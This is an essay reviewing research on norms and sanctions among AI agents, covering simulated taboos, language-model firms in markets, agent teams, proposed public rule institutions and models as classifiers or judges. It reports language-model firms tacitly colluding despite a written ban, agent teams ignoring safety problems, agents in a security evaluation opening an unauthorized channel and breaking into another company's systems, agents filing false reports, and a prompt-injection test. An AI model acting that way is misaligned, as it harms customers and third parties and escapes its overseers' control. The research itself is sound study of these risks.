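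Eight agents at a time move around a field of berries in 24 colors. Each berry is worth 4 points, but the pink ones are poisonous. One hundred steps after eating a pink berry, an agent starts to receive only 1 point per berry. By then it has usually eaten many others, so the cause is hard to identify. Agents can also fire a beam at each other, in which case the shooter normally loses 20 points and the target loses 35.

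Five populations of 12 agents each were trained without rules. In another 15 populations, eating the poisonous type of berry was taboo. An agent that ate one was marked by a change of color that the other agents could see but it could not. Any agent that shot a marked agent gained 15 points instead of losing the usual 20. In a further 15 populations, eating one harmless type of berry was also taboo and had the same consequences.

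Agents without rules never learned to avoid the poison, but agents with the useful taboo did, and their groups earned more in total even after subtracting losses from punishment. Adding the useless taboo raised earnings further in the middle of training. When Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods, groups with both taboos earned significantly more than groups with only the useful one in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods. Two of these differences remained significant after correction for the ten comparisons. The advantage later disappeared.

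The researchers attribute this to a difference between punishing and obeying. An agent punishes any offense the same way, by noticing a marked agent, catching up with it and hitting it, but to obey it must learn which berries to avoid. A second taboo produced more offenders early on, which gave the agents more practice at punishing. Once they punished quickly and reliably, eating a pink berry brought an immediate loss, which is much easier to learn from than a delayed poison. A berry earns 4 points and a hit takes away 35, so eating a taboo berry loses points on average when the chance of being hit exceeds about one in nine.

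To check this explanation, the researchers placed trained agents alone in an empty room with one object. Agents trained with both taboos were quicker to shoot a marked agent and avoided the pink berry more. Among populations with only the useful taboo, those that punished more at first spent less time poisoned later, with a correlation of −0.79. With both taboos the correlation was −0.39, which could easily be chance in 15 populations. The comparison between the sets of rules is better evidence than these correlations, because the researchers assigned the rules to the populations.

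An earlier version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), also found that some populations with one taboo relapsed into shooting innocent agents, while populations with two did not. The useless taboo tended to help more when the poison was harder to identify, because the poison acted later or there were more kinds of berry, but the pattern was uneven.

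A second useful taboo would presumably have given the agents just as much practice without forbidding harmless food. The experiment therefore shows that a useless rule can do more good than harm for a while, but it gives no reason to prefer useless rules to useful ones.

Its punishers also have a much easier decision than Hadfield and Weingast's buyers, because they gain 15 by shooting, while the buyers lose 20 by boycotting. The mark disappears after the first hit, so one agent can punish an offender alone. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they supplied a "hefty reward" for punishing and did not show where it might come from. Paid punishment had reduced cooperation in the experiments with people, but this reward did not, possibly because it was tied to a prior classification.

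### An altar that always showed red

Köster's agents could see who had broken a rule but could not look up the rule itself. *Altared Environments* (2024), a draft conference paper, describes a similar game with an altar that displays the rule.

Sixteen agents plant and eat berries of three colors. Berries ripen faster when more of them are the same color, so everyone gains if all the agents plant one color. But planting earns nothing, so each agent does best to leave the work to others. The agents also prefer different colors, because half of them earn 2 points instead of 1 for eating red berries and the other half for eating green. Each agent takes on the color it last planted. After an agent eats, it may turn gray until it plants again, which exposes those that never plant. Any agent can zap another, which takes 10 points from the target.

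The researchers compared three versions of the game:

- With free sanctioning, zapping neither cost nor earned the zapper anything.
- With a hidden rule, an agent gained 10 points for zapping one that was not red and lost 10 for zapping one that was.
- With the altar, zapping had the same payoffs, but a patch in the middle of the map also showed a red berry. An agent that stepped on the patch kept the image in memory.

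Agents with free sanctioning never settled on a color. In the other two versions, trained agents had turned more than 95 percent of the berries red by the middle of an episode. Agents with the altar earned the most from eating berries, after subtracting losses from being zapped, and fewer of them avoided planting. They also punished offenders more as training went on, while agents under the hidden rule largely stopped punishing them.

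It is hard to tell what the altar contributed. It always showed red and the rewards always favored red, so an agent could learn to zap everything else without looking at the altar. Agents would have had to consult it if it had sometimes shown green, and *Altared Environments* suggests changing the displayed rule in future work. The comparison with free sanctioning doesn't isolate the altar's effect either, because agents in that version had neither a rule nor a reward for enforcing one. The draft also doesn't give the number of training runs, although reinforcement learning results can differ considerably between runs.

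### Which chieftain to follow

Hadfield and Weingast's buyers have only one classifier to consider, but a newcomer to a group may find several bodies claiming authority. *Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem with agents based on the language model GPT-4. In an imaginary farming village called Skymeadow, chieftains announce which fruit everyone should harvest. The established villagers follow a script that determines what they pick and whom they criticize. A newcomer arrives with the instruction to be a good citizen.

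Some newcomers had an additional program, the normative module. Before the newcomer acts, the module prompts the language model to predict whether the villagers would criticize the action and whether each chieftain would. It gives less weight to a chieftain whose views turn out not to match the villagers' criticism. For example, if each mismatch halves a chieftain's weight, a chieftain with three mismatches has one-eighth the weight of one with none.

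In the first experiment, all the villagers ignored the only chieftain, picked a different fruit, and criticized anyone who obeyed him. The newcomer with the module still tended to obey the chieftain when only one other villager was present, but almost completely stopped when there were five. A newcomer without the module often kept obeying even though nobody else did. The second experiment had several chieftains, and the villagers all followed the same one. The newcomer with the module picked that chieftain's fruit at least 90 percent of the time in every setting, while the one without it often failed to settle on that fruit, especially when there were few villagers.

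Sarkar and colleagues ran only three trials of each setting, so the exact percentages mean little. A newcomer could also have succeeded in both experiments by copying its neighbors, without working out whose orders they were following. Ruling out copying would require a test in which the chieftain switches to another fruit and the newcomer switches too before seeing the others do so.

The researchers also did not model a real harvest or any benefit from coordination. They only told the agents that the village does better if everyone picks the same fruit. Agents lose nothing by criticizing others. In one sample conversation, all four characters pick bananas, and half an hour later one of them still complains that many people are rushing to harvest apples. Such scolding would be useless as a guide to what anyone had done, even though it may sound like enforcement.

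A language model might also obey a norm because it learned the norm from its training data rather than from the group. Silly rules help experimenters avoid this problem. *Reading the Room* (2026) describes a test with 48 arbitrary norms, such as writing more than 400 words. The model has to infer these unstated norms from how members of a community interact.

### Fines for firms that divide a market

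The newcomer lost nothing by obeying a chieftain, but many rules forbid something profitable. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested such a rule on language models that each ran one of two competing firms. In every round the firms decide how much of two products to make, and each product's price falls as the firms' combined output of it rises. Earlier research had found that language models in this position often divide the market, even though nobody has told them to and they cannot talk to each other. Each firm concentrates on the product it can make more cheaply and leaves the other to its rival.

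The researchers compared three regimes, with 90 runs each, using six combinations of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first regime had no rule. The second included a written ban on collusion in each firm's instructions. The third used the researchers' Institutional AI framework, which relies on public rules and penalties and does not try to change each agent's preferences.

Under this framework, a public file lists the states a firm can be in, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, and what moves it from one to another. A program called the Oracle compares market data with fixed thresholds. If it finds signs of collusion, a second program, the Controller, imposes the penalty that the file specifies. Fines start at 35 percent of a round's profit and rise to 100 percent for repeated violations, with a minimum of $200. Firms can regain good standing by competing again.

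| | No rule | Written ban | Monitoring and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made little difference overall, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini firms colluded more with it than without it. McAdams's focal-point theory would predict that a ban alone achieves little here, because both firms gain from dividing the market and an announcement that they should stop gives neither a reason to.

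Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues use fines to deter firms from colluding, as in Becker's account of deterrence. The firms do not punish each other, and the customers whom collusion harms are not agents in the experiment. The experiment therefore supports public rules with automatic penalties but provides little evidence about decentralized enforcement.

The drop in collusion may also overstate the benefit to customers. The Oracle monitored specialization and market concentration, and the collusion score was based on the same measures. A firm could keep both low and still hold back output to raise prices. Profits fell by 16 percent, but the fines may account for part of that. The researchers warn that firms might learn to exploit fixed thresholds.

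The Controller imposed 427 fines, nearly five per run, and took no action in only nine runs, so the threat of fines alone did not keep firms honest. Firms facing fines also received a notice every round that explained what the Oracle was monitoring, where they stood and how to recover. Firms with only the written ban got no such feedback. A fourth regime with notices but no fines would have shown how much a public verdict affects conduct without a penalty.

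### Teams that leave safety to someone else

Written standards worked better for agents that were on the same team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of language-model agents with single agents and found that the teams often behaved less safely. The gap in safety between teams and single agents was not consistently smaller for more capable models. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had the largest gap of the models tested on one task and the smallest on another.

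Much of the problem was diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to do less when others could act instead. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the whole system was safe. When they found a problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as another agent's job. This looks like the free-rider problem among punishers, except that an agent may not have to give up anything it is trying to keep in order to check. The agents may instead have picked up the habit from human writing about teamwork, or have been unclear about their roles.

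Making a particular agent responsible for the safety of the whole system reliably helped, as did having a coordinating agent publish a document that specified the safety requirements. The agent responsible for safety resembles the specialized enforcer in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model. Having agents criticize each other's work or coordinate in a group chat did not reliably help.

The document is closer to a public classification, because all the agents can see what counts as a failure and know that the others can see it too. But they may have followed it simply because it came from the agent coordinating their work. Giving each agent the same document privately would help distinguish these explanations. If common knowledge matters, the private version should work less well.

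The firms in the market experiment ignored the written ban because obeying it would have reduced the profit they were trying to maximize. In a team, meeting the safety requirements may conflict much less with completing the task. A published standard can then help even without penalties, by making clear what each agent has to check.

### Whether agents will pay to punish

The experiments differ in who does the punishing and why:

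| Experiment | What classifies acts | Who punishes | Reason to punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | rules that all members know | a fixed share of members | assumed |
| Köster and colleagues | marks that the game puts on offenders | agents that learn to do so | 15 points per offender hit |
| *Altared Environments* | fixed payoffs, which the altar displays | agents that learn to do so | 10 points per offender hit |
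| Sarkar and colleagues | chieftains | scripted villagers | part of the script |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | a program with fixed thresholds | another program | automatic |

Agents learned to comply in several of these experiments. The evidence that they learned to read a classifier is weaker, because the altar never changed and the newcomer could copy its neighbors. Hadfield and Weingast's buyers give up a profitable deal today because joint punishment will protect them later, but no agent in these experiments had to do this.

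*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), by David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, tested language models in a game in which everyone benefits from contributions to a common pool but each player does best by contributing nothing. The models could join either a group without sanctions or one whose members could spend points to punish or reward each other. Some models sustained high levels of cooperation, while OpenAI's o1 reasoning models struggled to cooperate. However, no public body classified the contributions, and far more capable models have since replaced those in the study.

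In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) proposes placing matched populations of agents under different institutions so that researchers can attribute differences in results to the institutions. Törnberg's opening example shows that agents can coordinate on a large scale without an official classifier. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in an internal OpenAI security evaluation discovered an unauthorized way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and developed their own conventions. About 700 of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn about the evaluation.

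Törnberg also points out that seemingly separate agents may share the same AI model. This could weaken the reason to punish in Hadfield and Weingast's model, where a missed boycott is informative because each buyer's needs are private. Two copies with identical instructions may already predict each other well, but copies that work for different companies would still learn from each other's behavior, because their users' needs differ.

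Researchers could test the two-buyer model by having language models act as the buyers. Each buyer would lose 20 points by boycotting, the seller would stop cheating only if both joined, and there would always be a 90 percent chance of another round. The researchers would vary how often the classifier condemned conduct that each buyer considered wrong. If each buyer expects the other to join, the two-buyer model predicts boycotts when the classifier does this more than 11 percent of the time and none when it does so less often. Agents that boycotted at 5 percent would be punishing for some reason other than their own payoff, perhaps a habit from training. If they refused to boycott even at 50 percent, someone else would have to enforce a public classifier's verdicts.

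## A proposed public institution for AI agents to consult

Hadfield and two computer scientists, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, have proposed a public classifier for AI agents, which they call a Model Specification Institution (MSI), in *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (Knight First Amendment Institute, March 2026). They start from the premise that nobody can write instructions covering everything an agent will encounter. Hadfield and Koh make the same point in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), comparing an AI's training goals to a contract that inevitably leaves things out. For example, a retailer may tell its purchasing agent to choose suppliers by price, quality and punctuality, but not what to do when a supplier with a record of late deliveries offers to send money to the agent's own crypto wallet. An agent unsure what to do could ask the MSI, as a human manager could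 ask a colleague or a lawyer.

The MSI would draw its members from bodies such as citizen assemblies, expert panels and digital juries. Democratic procedures would determine how to select them, as the law does for judges and jurors, and AI developers would not choose them. The members would write a specification of the norms. Because the specification must be general, the MSI would also publish authoritative examples of compliant behavior. It would provide a public reward model, a program that scores an AI's behavior during training, so that different companies could train their agents to the same known standard.

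An agent that was still unsure about a case could also query the MSI while working. The query service would either put the question to a human jury or predict what a jury would decide. Juries would regularly hear real cases to keep the predictions in line with jurors' views.

Hadfield and Weingast objected to relying on a sage who answers every question but never explains. The MSI's document and examples address much of that objection by letting agents work out routine cases for themselves. Queries would still reveal a retailer's plans, as questions to the sage would. And if the juries only vote, as Athenian juries did, other agents will learn the result but not which facts mattered.

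### An official puts pressure on a retailer

In one of the proposal's examples, a large retailer's agent chooses among perhaps thousands of suppliers. The agent sees a message from a local elected official urging the retailer to stop buying from one of them. The official might complain that the supplier opposed his re-election, engaged in unfair labor practices or insulted a wealthy resident.

Suppose the retailer belongs to a trade association with an MSI, whose specification commits members to ensuring that their agents resist political pressure when choosing suppliers. If the complaint is about the election, this general rule is enough for the agent to infer that dropping the supplier would be wrong, so it disregards the message and continues comparing prices.

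The labor complaint is harder, because a supplier that mistreats its workers may deserve to lose business no matter who points it out. The agent needs to know whether a court or regulator has established the violation, and whether the labor rule itself is controversial. If none of the published examples is close enough, the agent sends the facts to the query service. The service might answer that members may drop a supplier after an official finding but not on a politician's word alone. The agent then looks for a finding and, if there is none, keeps the supplier. The agent would probably have to ask about the insult too, because the community might value civility in business or might regard the official's request as special treatment for the rich.

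If the agent gives in to the official, other suppliers have reason to be wary of the retailer, since the next message could be about them. Their agents might demand payment in advance or sell to someone else. If the official can cost the retailer 30,000 by delaying a permit, and each supplier's business is worth 1,000 to it, the retailer will resist only if it expects more than thirty suppliers to leave if it gives in. Suppliers are more likely to leave in such numbers if they all rely on the same public ruling.

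But the suppliers first have to find out what happened. The buyers in Hadfield and Weingast's model see every delivery, whereas the official's message may exist only in the retailer's records. Retailers also often drop suppliers for ordinary reasons, so the supplier that lost the contract would have trouble proving why.

### Voluntary and compulsory versions

Retailers could choose whether to join the association's MSI. Some might join because customers or suppliers value membership, and others because it saves them from supervising every decision their agents make. But if the members also agreed to stop dealing with any retailer that broke the rule, their agreement would start to resemble the dress designers' boycott that the US Supreme Court held unlawful. Rival associations could also publish conflicting specifications, so a retailer's agent and a supplier's agent might follow different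 ones.

Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell suggest legislation for matters that a city, state or country does not want to leave to individual choice. The law could require agents to obey legal rules and to consider them when choosing whom to deal with. Banks already have similar duties, such as refusing to serve criminals. An agent could use a state-provided MSI to check whether a court order is valid, for example when a supplier claims to have won a judgment against the retailer. For ambiguous questions, the MSI could offer guidance from licensed lawyers or rulings from representative juries.

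Looking up a court order requires little judgment, and similar systems already work. For instance, online platforms check files against shared databases of digital fingerprints of known child abuse images. Deciding whether an insult justifies ending a contract is much harder.

A compulsory MSI would cover retailers that would never join voluntarily and give everyone the same standard. But retailers would then comply at least partly because regulators would otherwise penalize them, as banks do when they turn criminals away, so enforcement would again depend on officials. Hadfield and Weingast's own argument about policing implies that this would weaken the government's incentive to keep its rules fair. A state-run body would also be in an awkward position when ruling on pressure from a politician who helps set its budget.

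### The sanctioning equilibrium

The proposal uses a Markov game to formally define the order that an MSI would support. A Markov game is a series of situations in which everyone's actions determine the payoffs and the next situation. A classification scheme, C, labels each possible action in each situation as permissible or impermissible. A sanctioning scheme, σ, gives the probability of each response an agent might make to a violation it observes. The two form a sanctioning equilibrium if the agents' joint plan triggers these sanctions after violations and no agent could do better by departing from that plan on its own.

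In the two-buyer example, C labels cheating impermissible, and under σ both buyers are certain to stay away for one period. But as worded, the definition also allows the empty threats that the 2012 model ruled out, because it does not require agents to still want to punish after a violation. Agents that people are meant to rely on as enforcers would have to meet that condition too.

An agent that joins a new community does not know C or σ and has to infer them. The proposal calls an agent normatively competent if, across the communities it might join, it does nearly as well as an agent that already knew the rules. It cannot always do equally well, because it may break rules while learning them. If it breaks ten rules once each and loses 5 points each time, it finishes 50 points behind. *NormGym* (2026) tests this ability in a simulated community with an arbitrary hidden norm. The newcomer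 has its own task and must work out the norm from how the others behave and what they punish.

A competent agent might still take bribes whenever nobody could catch it. The proposal therefore defines normative compliance separately, by counting how many more punishable acts, punished or not, an agent commits than it would in equilibrium.

### Whether agents should punish

Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell want agents to refuse to deal with businesses that break the law, because otherwise people and companies will have less reason to obey the law as agents take over purchasing. Suppose a supplier has 100 customers, gains 30 by ignoring a court judgment and loses 1 for each customer who leaves. If people make all the purchasing decisions and half of them would leave, the supplier would lose 50, so it obeys the judgment. If 60 of the customers switch to agents that consider only price and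 quality, half of the other 40 would leave. The supplier would then lose 20 and could profitably ignore the judgment.

The proposal does not treat agents as citizens with political views of their own. For example, agents should not press business partners to support a party. In an earlier talk, *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025) asked whether people would want agents to boycott a company that had discriminated by race in hiring, but left the question open.

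One danger is that agents would punish too efficiently. When people organize a boycott, some hesitate or ignore it, which gives a wrongly accused business time to respond. Thousands of agents consulting the same service could all drop a small supplier within minutes. Mail servers already apply blocklists automatically, but a blocked sender usually loses only email. The supplier could lose all its income.

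A deeper difficulty is that the proposal could weaken what keeps the classifier fair. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, buyers stop boycotting on behalf of a classifier that no longer serves them, but an agent trained to comply regardless of punishment might go on enforcing verdicts that harm its own user. The proposal partly accounts for this by calling for agents to distinguish deliberate challenges to a norm from mistakes and to tell their users the likely downsides of following or breaking a norm. But users would also have to keep the power to withdraw their agents' support for the classifier, and a law that made enforcement compulsory would take away much of that power.

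An audience member at the 2025 talk raised a similar worry, that as institutions depend less on people, they may treat them worse. Hadfield replied that AI agents could follow human institutions without voting or sitting on juries. That would keep people in charge of judging, but the worry also applies to enforcement.

### Specifications written by developers

AI developers currently write their own specifications. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how OpenAI does this. Anyone at OpenAI can suggest changes to the Model Spec, and staff from across the company approve the final text. The public can comment, and OpenAI has made many changes in response, but outsiders have no vote. The document combines a small set of hard rules with defaults that users or developers can override, and illustrates them with examples of compliant and non-compliant answers. OpenAI usually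 aims to keep the document up to three months ahead of its models' current behavior, and acknowledges that the models do not yet follow it completely.

This resembles an MSI in that the standard is public and comes with examples. Hadfield complained in 2025 that developers' "constitutions" were secret. That is less true of OpenAI, which has published versions of its document since 2024, though not the details of its training. But OpenAI decides what the document means and whether its own models have violated it, so the arrangement lacks the attribute of neutrality.

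The Model Spec also has a different purpose. It ranks instructions from OpenAI, the businesses that build on its models, and users. If the retailer told its agent to do what the official wanted, the agent would probably obey unless doing so broke a hard rule, such as the one against violating the law. Because the document describes how OpenAI's models should behave, it gives a supplier's agent no guidance on whether to stop dealing with the retailer.

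### Whose agent is it?

Sanctions do little to deter an agent that can return under a new name. Chan and colleagues propose linking agents to people or companies, and they also suggest behavioral certificates. A certificate could state which tools an agent can use, how much human review it gets or how it handles confidential data. Other agents could refuse to deal with an agent that lacked the right certificate, and the issuer could revoke a certificate that was no longer accurate. Today's certificate authorities confirm who controls a website, which is much easier than vouching for how an agent will behave, particularly if its owner can modify it after certification.

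The issuer also has to check what it certifies. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, later renamed TrustARC, which certified websites' privacy practices, often without checking them. One study found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones, probably because the certificate was most useful to companies that people had reason to distrust.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes an independent legal registry that ties every agent to an identified person or company. Software would check each act against contracts and current law, and revoking an agent's authority would work as a legal kill switch. The paper argues that organizations should admit only registered agents, so private parties would carry out part of the enforcement by excluding the rest. It lists the registry's governance and testing in practice among its open questions.

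Another possibility is to make agents themselves answerable. Hadfield suspects that courts will eventually let people sue an agent directly, as they can sue a corporation, which would require the agent to have assets. Delaware has proposed a new type of corporate entity for autonomous agents, according to PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026). This might help when nobody can trace an agent's owner or when the agent has none, as in a case that Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026) describes. Registration would help an MSI direct sanctions at the right party, but it would not establish which acts deserve them.

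### Money, appeals and false complaints

The proposal does not cover who would pay for an MSI. Paying twelve jurors $20 an hour for half an hour each would cost $120 per case. If an agent had 1,000 doubtful decisions a day and a jury heard each one, the cost would be $120,000 a day. If juries heard one case in a thousand and software predicted the rest, jurors' pay would come to 12 cents per decision, but the service would depend heavily on how well the software predicts juries.

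Subscription fees could make an MSI reluctant to offend its largest members. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Jack Clark had earlier suggested that companies buy regulation from government-licensed private regulators. Hadfield and Clark concede that governments would need new licensing systems and that the whole plan may be infeasible.

The proposal also does not set out an appeals process. The retailer's agent would describe the supplier's conduct, and the supplier might not know about the query. To meet Hadfield and Weingast's demand for an open process, the MSI would at least have to notify the supplier and hear its side before other agents acted on the ruling. This could take days, but the retailer's agent needs an answer in seconds. The MSI could give a provisional answer for that one transaction and hold a hearing before publishing anything that might set off a wider boycott.

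An MSI that acted on complaints would also attract false ones, because rival businesses, unlike Hadfield and Weingast's buyers, have a motive to invent them. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated language-model agents that could report each other for breaking norms, where any report removed its target. In one set of runs, half the agents had received extra training on bad advice and insecure code. Although they had not been trained to file false reports, these agents filed many in two competitive settings, social media marketing and chatbot services, and well-behaved agents disappeared almost as fast as the others. In a shared fishery, where overfishing hurt them too, their reports were mostly accurate.

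Having a small model check each report helped. The most consistent method also gave each agent a reliability score, and ranked first or second in 11 of 12 test conditions. The score is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f)),

where v is the number of reports the checker upheld, f is the number it rejected and k sets the size of the penalty. If k is 3, a newcomer's score starts at two-thirds and falls to one-third after one rejected report and one-sixth after two. Reports from agents with low scores count for less, so an agent can't easily offset many false reports with a few true ones. A central mechanism removed the offenders in these simulations, so they do not show whether agents would act on a verdict independently.

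If agents ignored an MSI, a trade association could expel their owners and a certificate issuer could revoke their certificates. Neither penalty would matter much if other agents kept dealing with them. Many agents already deal with one another without any such institution. *Governance by Design* (Ruan 2026) examined the network around OpenClaw, open-source software for running agents, whose social site had more than 770,000 registered agents. The paper found public evidence for at most 19 percent of the 64 governance functions it looked for. The list of functions came from a sociological theory that not everyone accepts, but the finding that active enforcement was nearly absent does not depend on that theory.

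No MSI appears to be in operation yet. In a CV dated June, Hadfield (2026) lists unfinished studies of classification institutions, including one about the altar, but no pilot of an MSI. A pilot could start with the lookup of court judgments, which needs no jury, and record whether purchasing agents reject suppliers that have ignored those judgments.

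## Language models as the classifier

An MSI whose juries can hear only one doubtful case in a thousand will probably need a language model to classify the rest. AI companies already use models for similar work, such as deciding whether a message breaks a content policy.

### Reading a policy at the time of use

To build a traditional content classifier, developers collect thousands of messages that people have labeled safe or unsafe and train a program to reproduce the labels. The program does not receive the policy itself, so the developers have to retrain it when the policy changes. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that instead takes a written policy from the user, along with the content to classify, and returns a verdict with its reasoning.

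A retailers' association could give such a model the facts of a case and the rule that members may drop a supplier after an official finding but not on a politician's word alone. The association could change the rule by editing a sentence. Anyone can download gpt-oss-safeguard and run it on their own computers, because OpenAI published its weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds.

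OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) reports its accuracy on a test that supplied several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels for all of them. The larger version was correct 46.3 percent of the time and the smaller one 43.6 percent, slightly better than the much bigger GPT-5 in its reasoning mode. The test is strict, since a model that was right 86 percent of the time on each of five policies would match all five only 47 percent of the time if its errors were unrelated. Still, OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better.

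The person under judgment may also try to manipulate the model. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could make its models say "access granted" against the operator's instructions. The larger model resisted 73 percent of the time and the smaller one 51 percent. OpenAI ran this test in a chat setting, which it did not design these models for, but a supplier could hide a similar instruction in an invoice.

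### Labels for facts and labels for violations

A classifier trained on human labels depends on the question people were asked. *Judging facts, judging norms* (*Science Advances*, 2023), by Aparna Balagopalan, David Madras and colleagues, including Hadfield, compared two kinds of question. Some people labeled only facts, such as whether a dog in a photograph looked aggressive, and the researchers inferred from their answers whether the dog broke a housing rule. Others saw the rule and judged the violation directly. The factual labels implied more violations, perhaps because people can think a dog looks aggressive without thinking it should be banned. Models trained on the factual labels were harsher than people who had considered the rule.

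OpenAI avoided this mistake when it trained the internal tool behind gpt-oss-safeguard by rewarding the tool for matching experts' judgments about how a policy applies. But those experts judge on OpenAI's behalf, and a trade association's members might read the same policy differently. This is one reason to check a model against juries.

Agents might instead learn a community's norms by watching what it punishes, without a written policy. *Reading the Room* found that language models do this badly. Newcomers to its debating groups received no help unless they followed a hidden norm. Given only a record of earlier debates, they mostly failed, even when they used a Claude Sonnet model. Adding a program to infer the norm helped, but unevenly. The newcomers also copied habits that nobody enforced. In one group the norm was to include a certain symbol, but the members also used a triangle and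 two odd words, and the newcomer's program classified all four as compulsory. Penalizing such copying did not end it, so a written rule still seems valuable.

### One model for everyone or many readers of one text

A public institution could run one model that answers every agent's questions, or it could publish its rules and let each agent's own model interpret them. The second arrangement keeps agents' plans private and has no central service that could fail, but it coordinates sanctions only if the models reach the same verdicts.

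In 2025, language models often disagreed about whether a response complied with the same written rules. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 410,000 requests that forced a choice between two worthwhile values, such as following instructions and giving sound business advice. They gave three models the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec and asked them to judge whether 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models complied with it. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 percent as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5 percent and OpenAI's o3 35.5 percent. Any two judges agreed on 67.5 to 76.8 percent of the responses, depending on the pair. Judges that flagged responses at random at these rates would have agreed on slightly more than half.

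In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the response outlined one. o3 passed the response because it found no false statement in it, while Claude 4 Sonnet marked it as a violation of the factual accuracy requirement because it left out well-established theories. The models disagreed because the requirement did not settle whether omission counts as inaccuracy, not because either had overlooked something.

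The scenarios were deliberately difficult, so models probably agree more often on routine questions. But disputed cases are the ones that need a classifier, and this much disagreement would badly damage a boycott. Suppose, for instance, that buyer B's model classifies three cases in ten differently from buyer A's. If B then fails to join a boycott, A's confidence in B's support should fall only from 90 to 73 percent, so B risks little by skipping one.

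Models differ even more when they have no common text to interpret. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner reports a study of 158,388 decisions about whether to break a contract when a better offer comes along and damages would fully compensate the other side. Given the same facts, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9 percent of the time. Both models correctly calculated when breaking it would be profitable. These figures measure the models' leanings, which could also influence how they read a vague rule. Rizner, who works for a legal software company, suggests that parties name a "model of record" in their contracts, which would give them an agreed interpreter as well as an agreed text.

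### The same facts in different words

A shared model can still give contradictory answers when the wording of a question changes. This matters to courts because an American appeals judge, Kevin Newsom, has consulted language models about the ordinary meaning of words. In one case, the question was whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping" under an insurance policy, though the outcome did not depend on the answer.

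In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) asked fifteen models about 138 insurance disputes, wording the question nine ways for each dispute. Some versions reversed "yes or no", some swapped the order of two options, and others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that the customer was covered. Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same verdict in every version.

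This makes the models look more erratic than the best of them were. Most were small, several had not been trained to follow instructions, and one used GPT-2's technology from 2019. Some of the questions, such as whether one disagrees with the statement that John is not covered, would confuse a person too. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in all nine versions for only five of the 138 disputes, but it did so in at least seven versions for 125 of them. Even so, a party who could choose the wording could often have got the answer it wanted.

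*FramingQA* (2026) found a similar problem when it tested nine open models on questions in law, medicine, finance and robotics, some of which included a misleading premise or hinted at the answer the user expected. Even models that were accurate on average under each framing could change their answer to a particular question when the framing changed. The largest model tested had 70 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the results don't settle how much the problem affects the strongest models.

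An institution can reduce this problem by writing the question itself and having the parties fill in a form. The parties will still describe and argue about the facts, and some will argue better than others. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, propose a way to measure how much this affects the verdict. They took fifteen appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales on which the human judges had disagreed. Models of varying skill wrote arguments for each side, and other models decided the cases. A judge is more persuadable if its verdicts depend more on who wrote the arguments. Some persuadability is desirable, since a hearing is pointless if no argument can change the result. But if a skilled advocate can win either side of most cases, a large retailer will have an advantage over a small supplier because it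 can afford better advocates.

### Judge AI

On questions with a clear legal answer, language models can be more consistent than people. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated an experiment that other researchers had run with 31 US federal judges. The case was an appeal in an international war crimes trial, with four versions that varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent.

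Sympathy influenced the human judges, but precedent had little effect on them. OpenAI's GPT-4o, like law students in the same experiment, followed precedent rather than sympathy. According to Tech.co's *Study*, GPT followed precedent in more than 90 percent of cases and the students in 85 percent. Posner and Saran could not change GPT's behavior by rewriting the instructions. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), their summary of the experiment, describes asking GPT to predict how a panel of judges would rule and telling it to take sympathy into account. GPT acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

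Posner and Saran count the model's strict rule-following against it, because experienced judges know when a rule leads to an unjust result. For Hadfield and Weingast's purposes it is partly an advantage, since buyers and sellers can more easily predict the decisions of a judge who sticks to the rules. But if a flood delays a shipment and the rule makes no exception for floods, the classifier will predictably condemn the supplier, and buyers will have to boycott over a delay that many of them would have excused.

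Later results strengthen the case that language models are consistent. In an April 2026 lecture, summarized in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner described an experiment on which jurisdiction's law applies to a dispute. Human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made mistakes, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and without error. A sentencing study, *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), found that every model it tested came closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges did. This is limited evidence of good judgment, because a model that always chose a typical sentence would also be close to the average.

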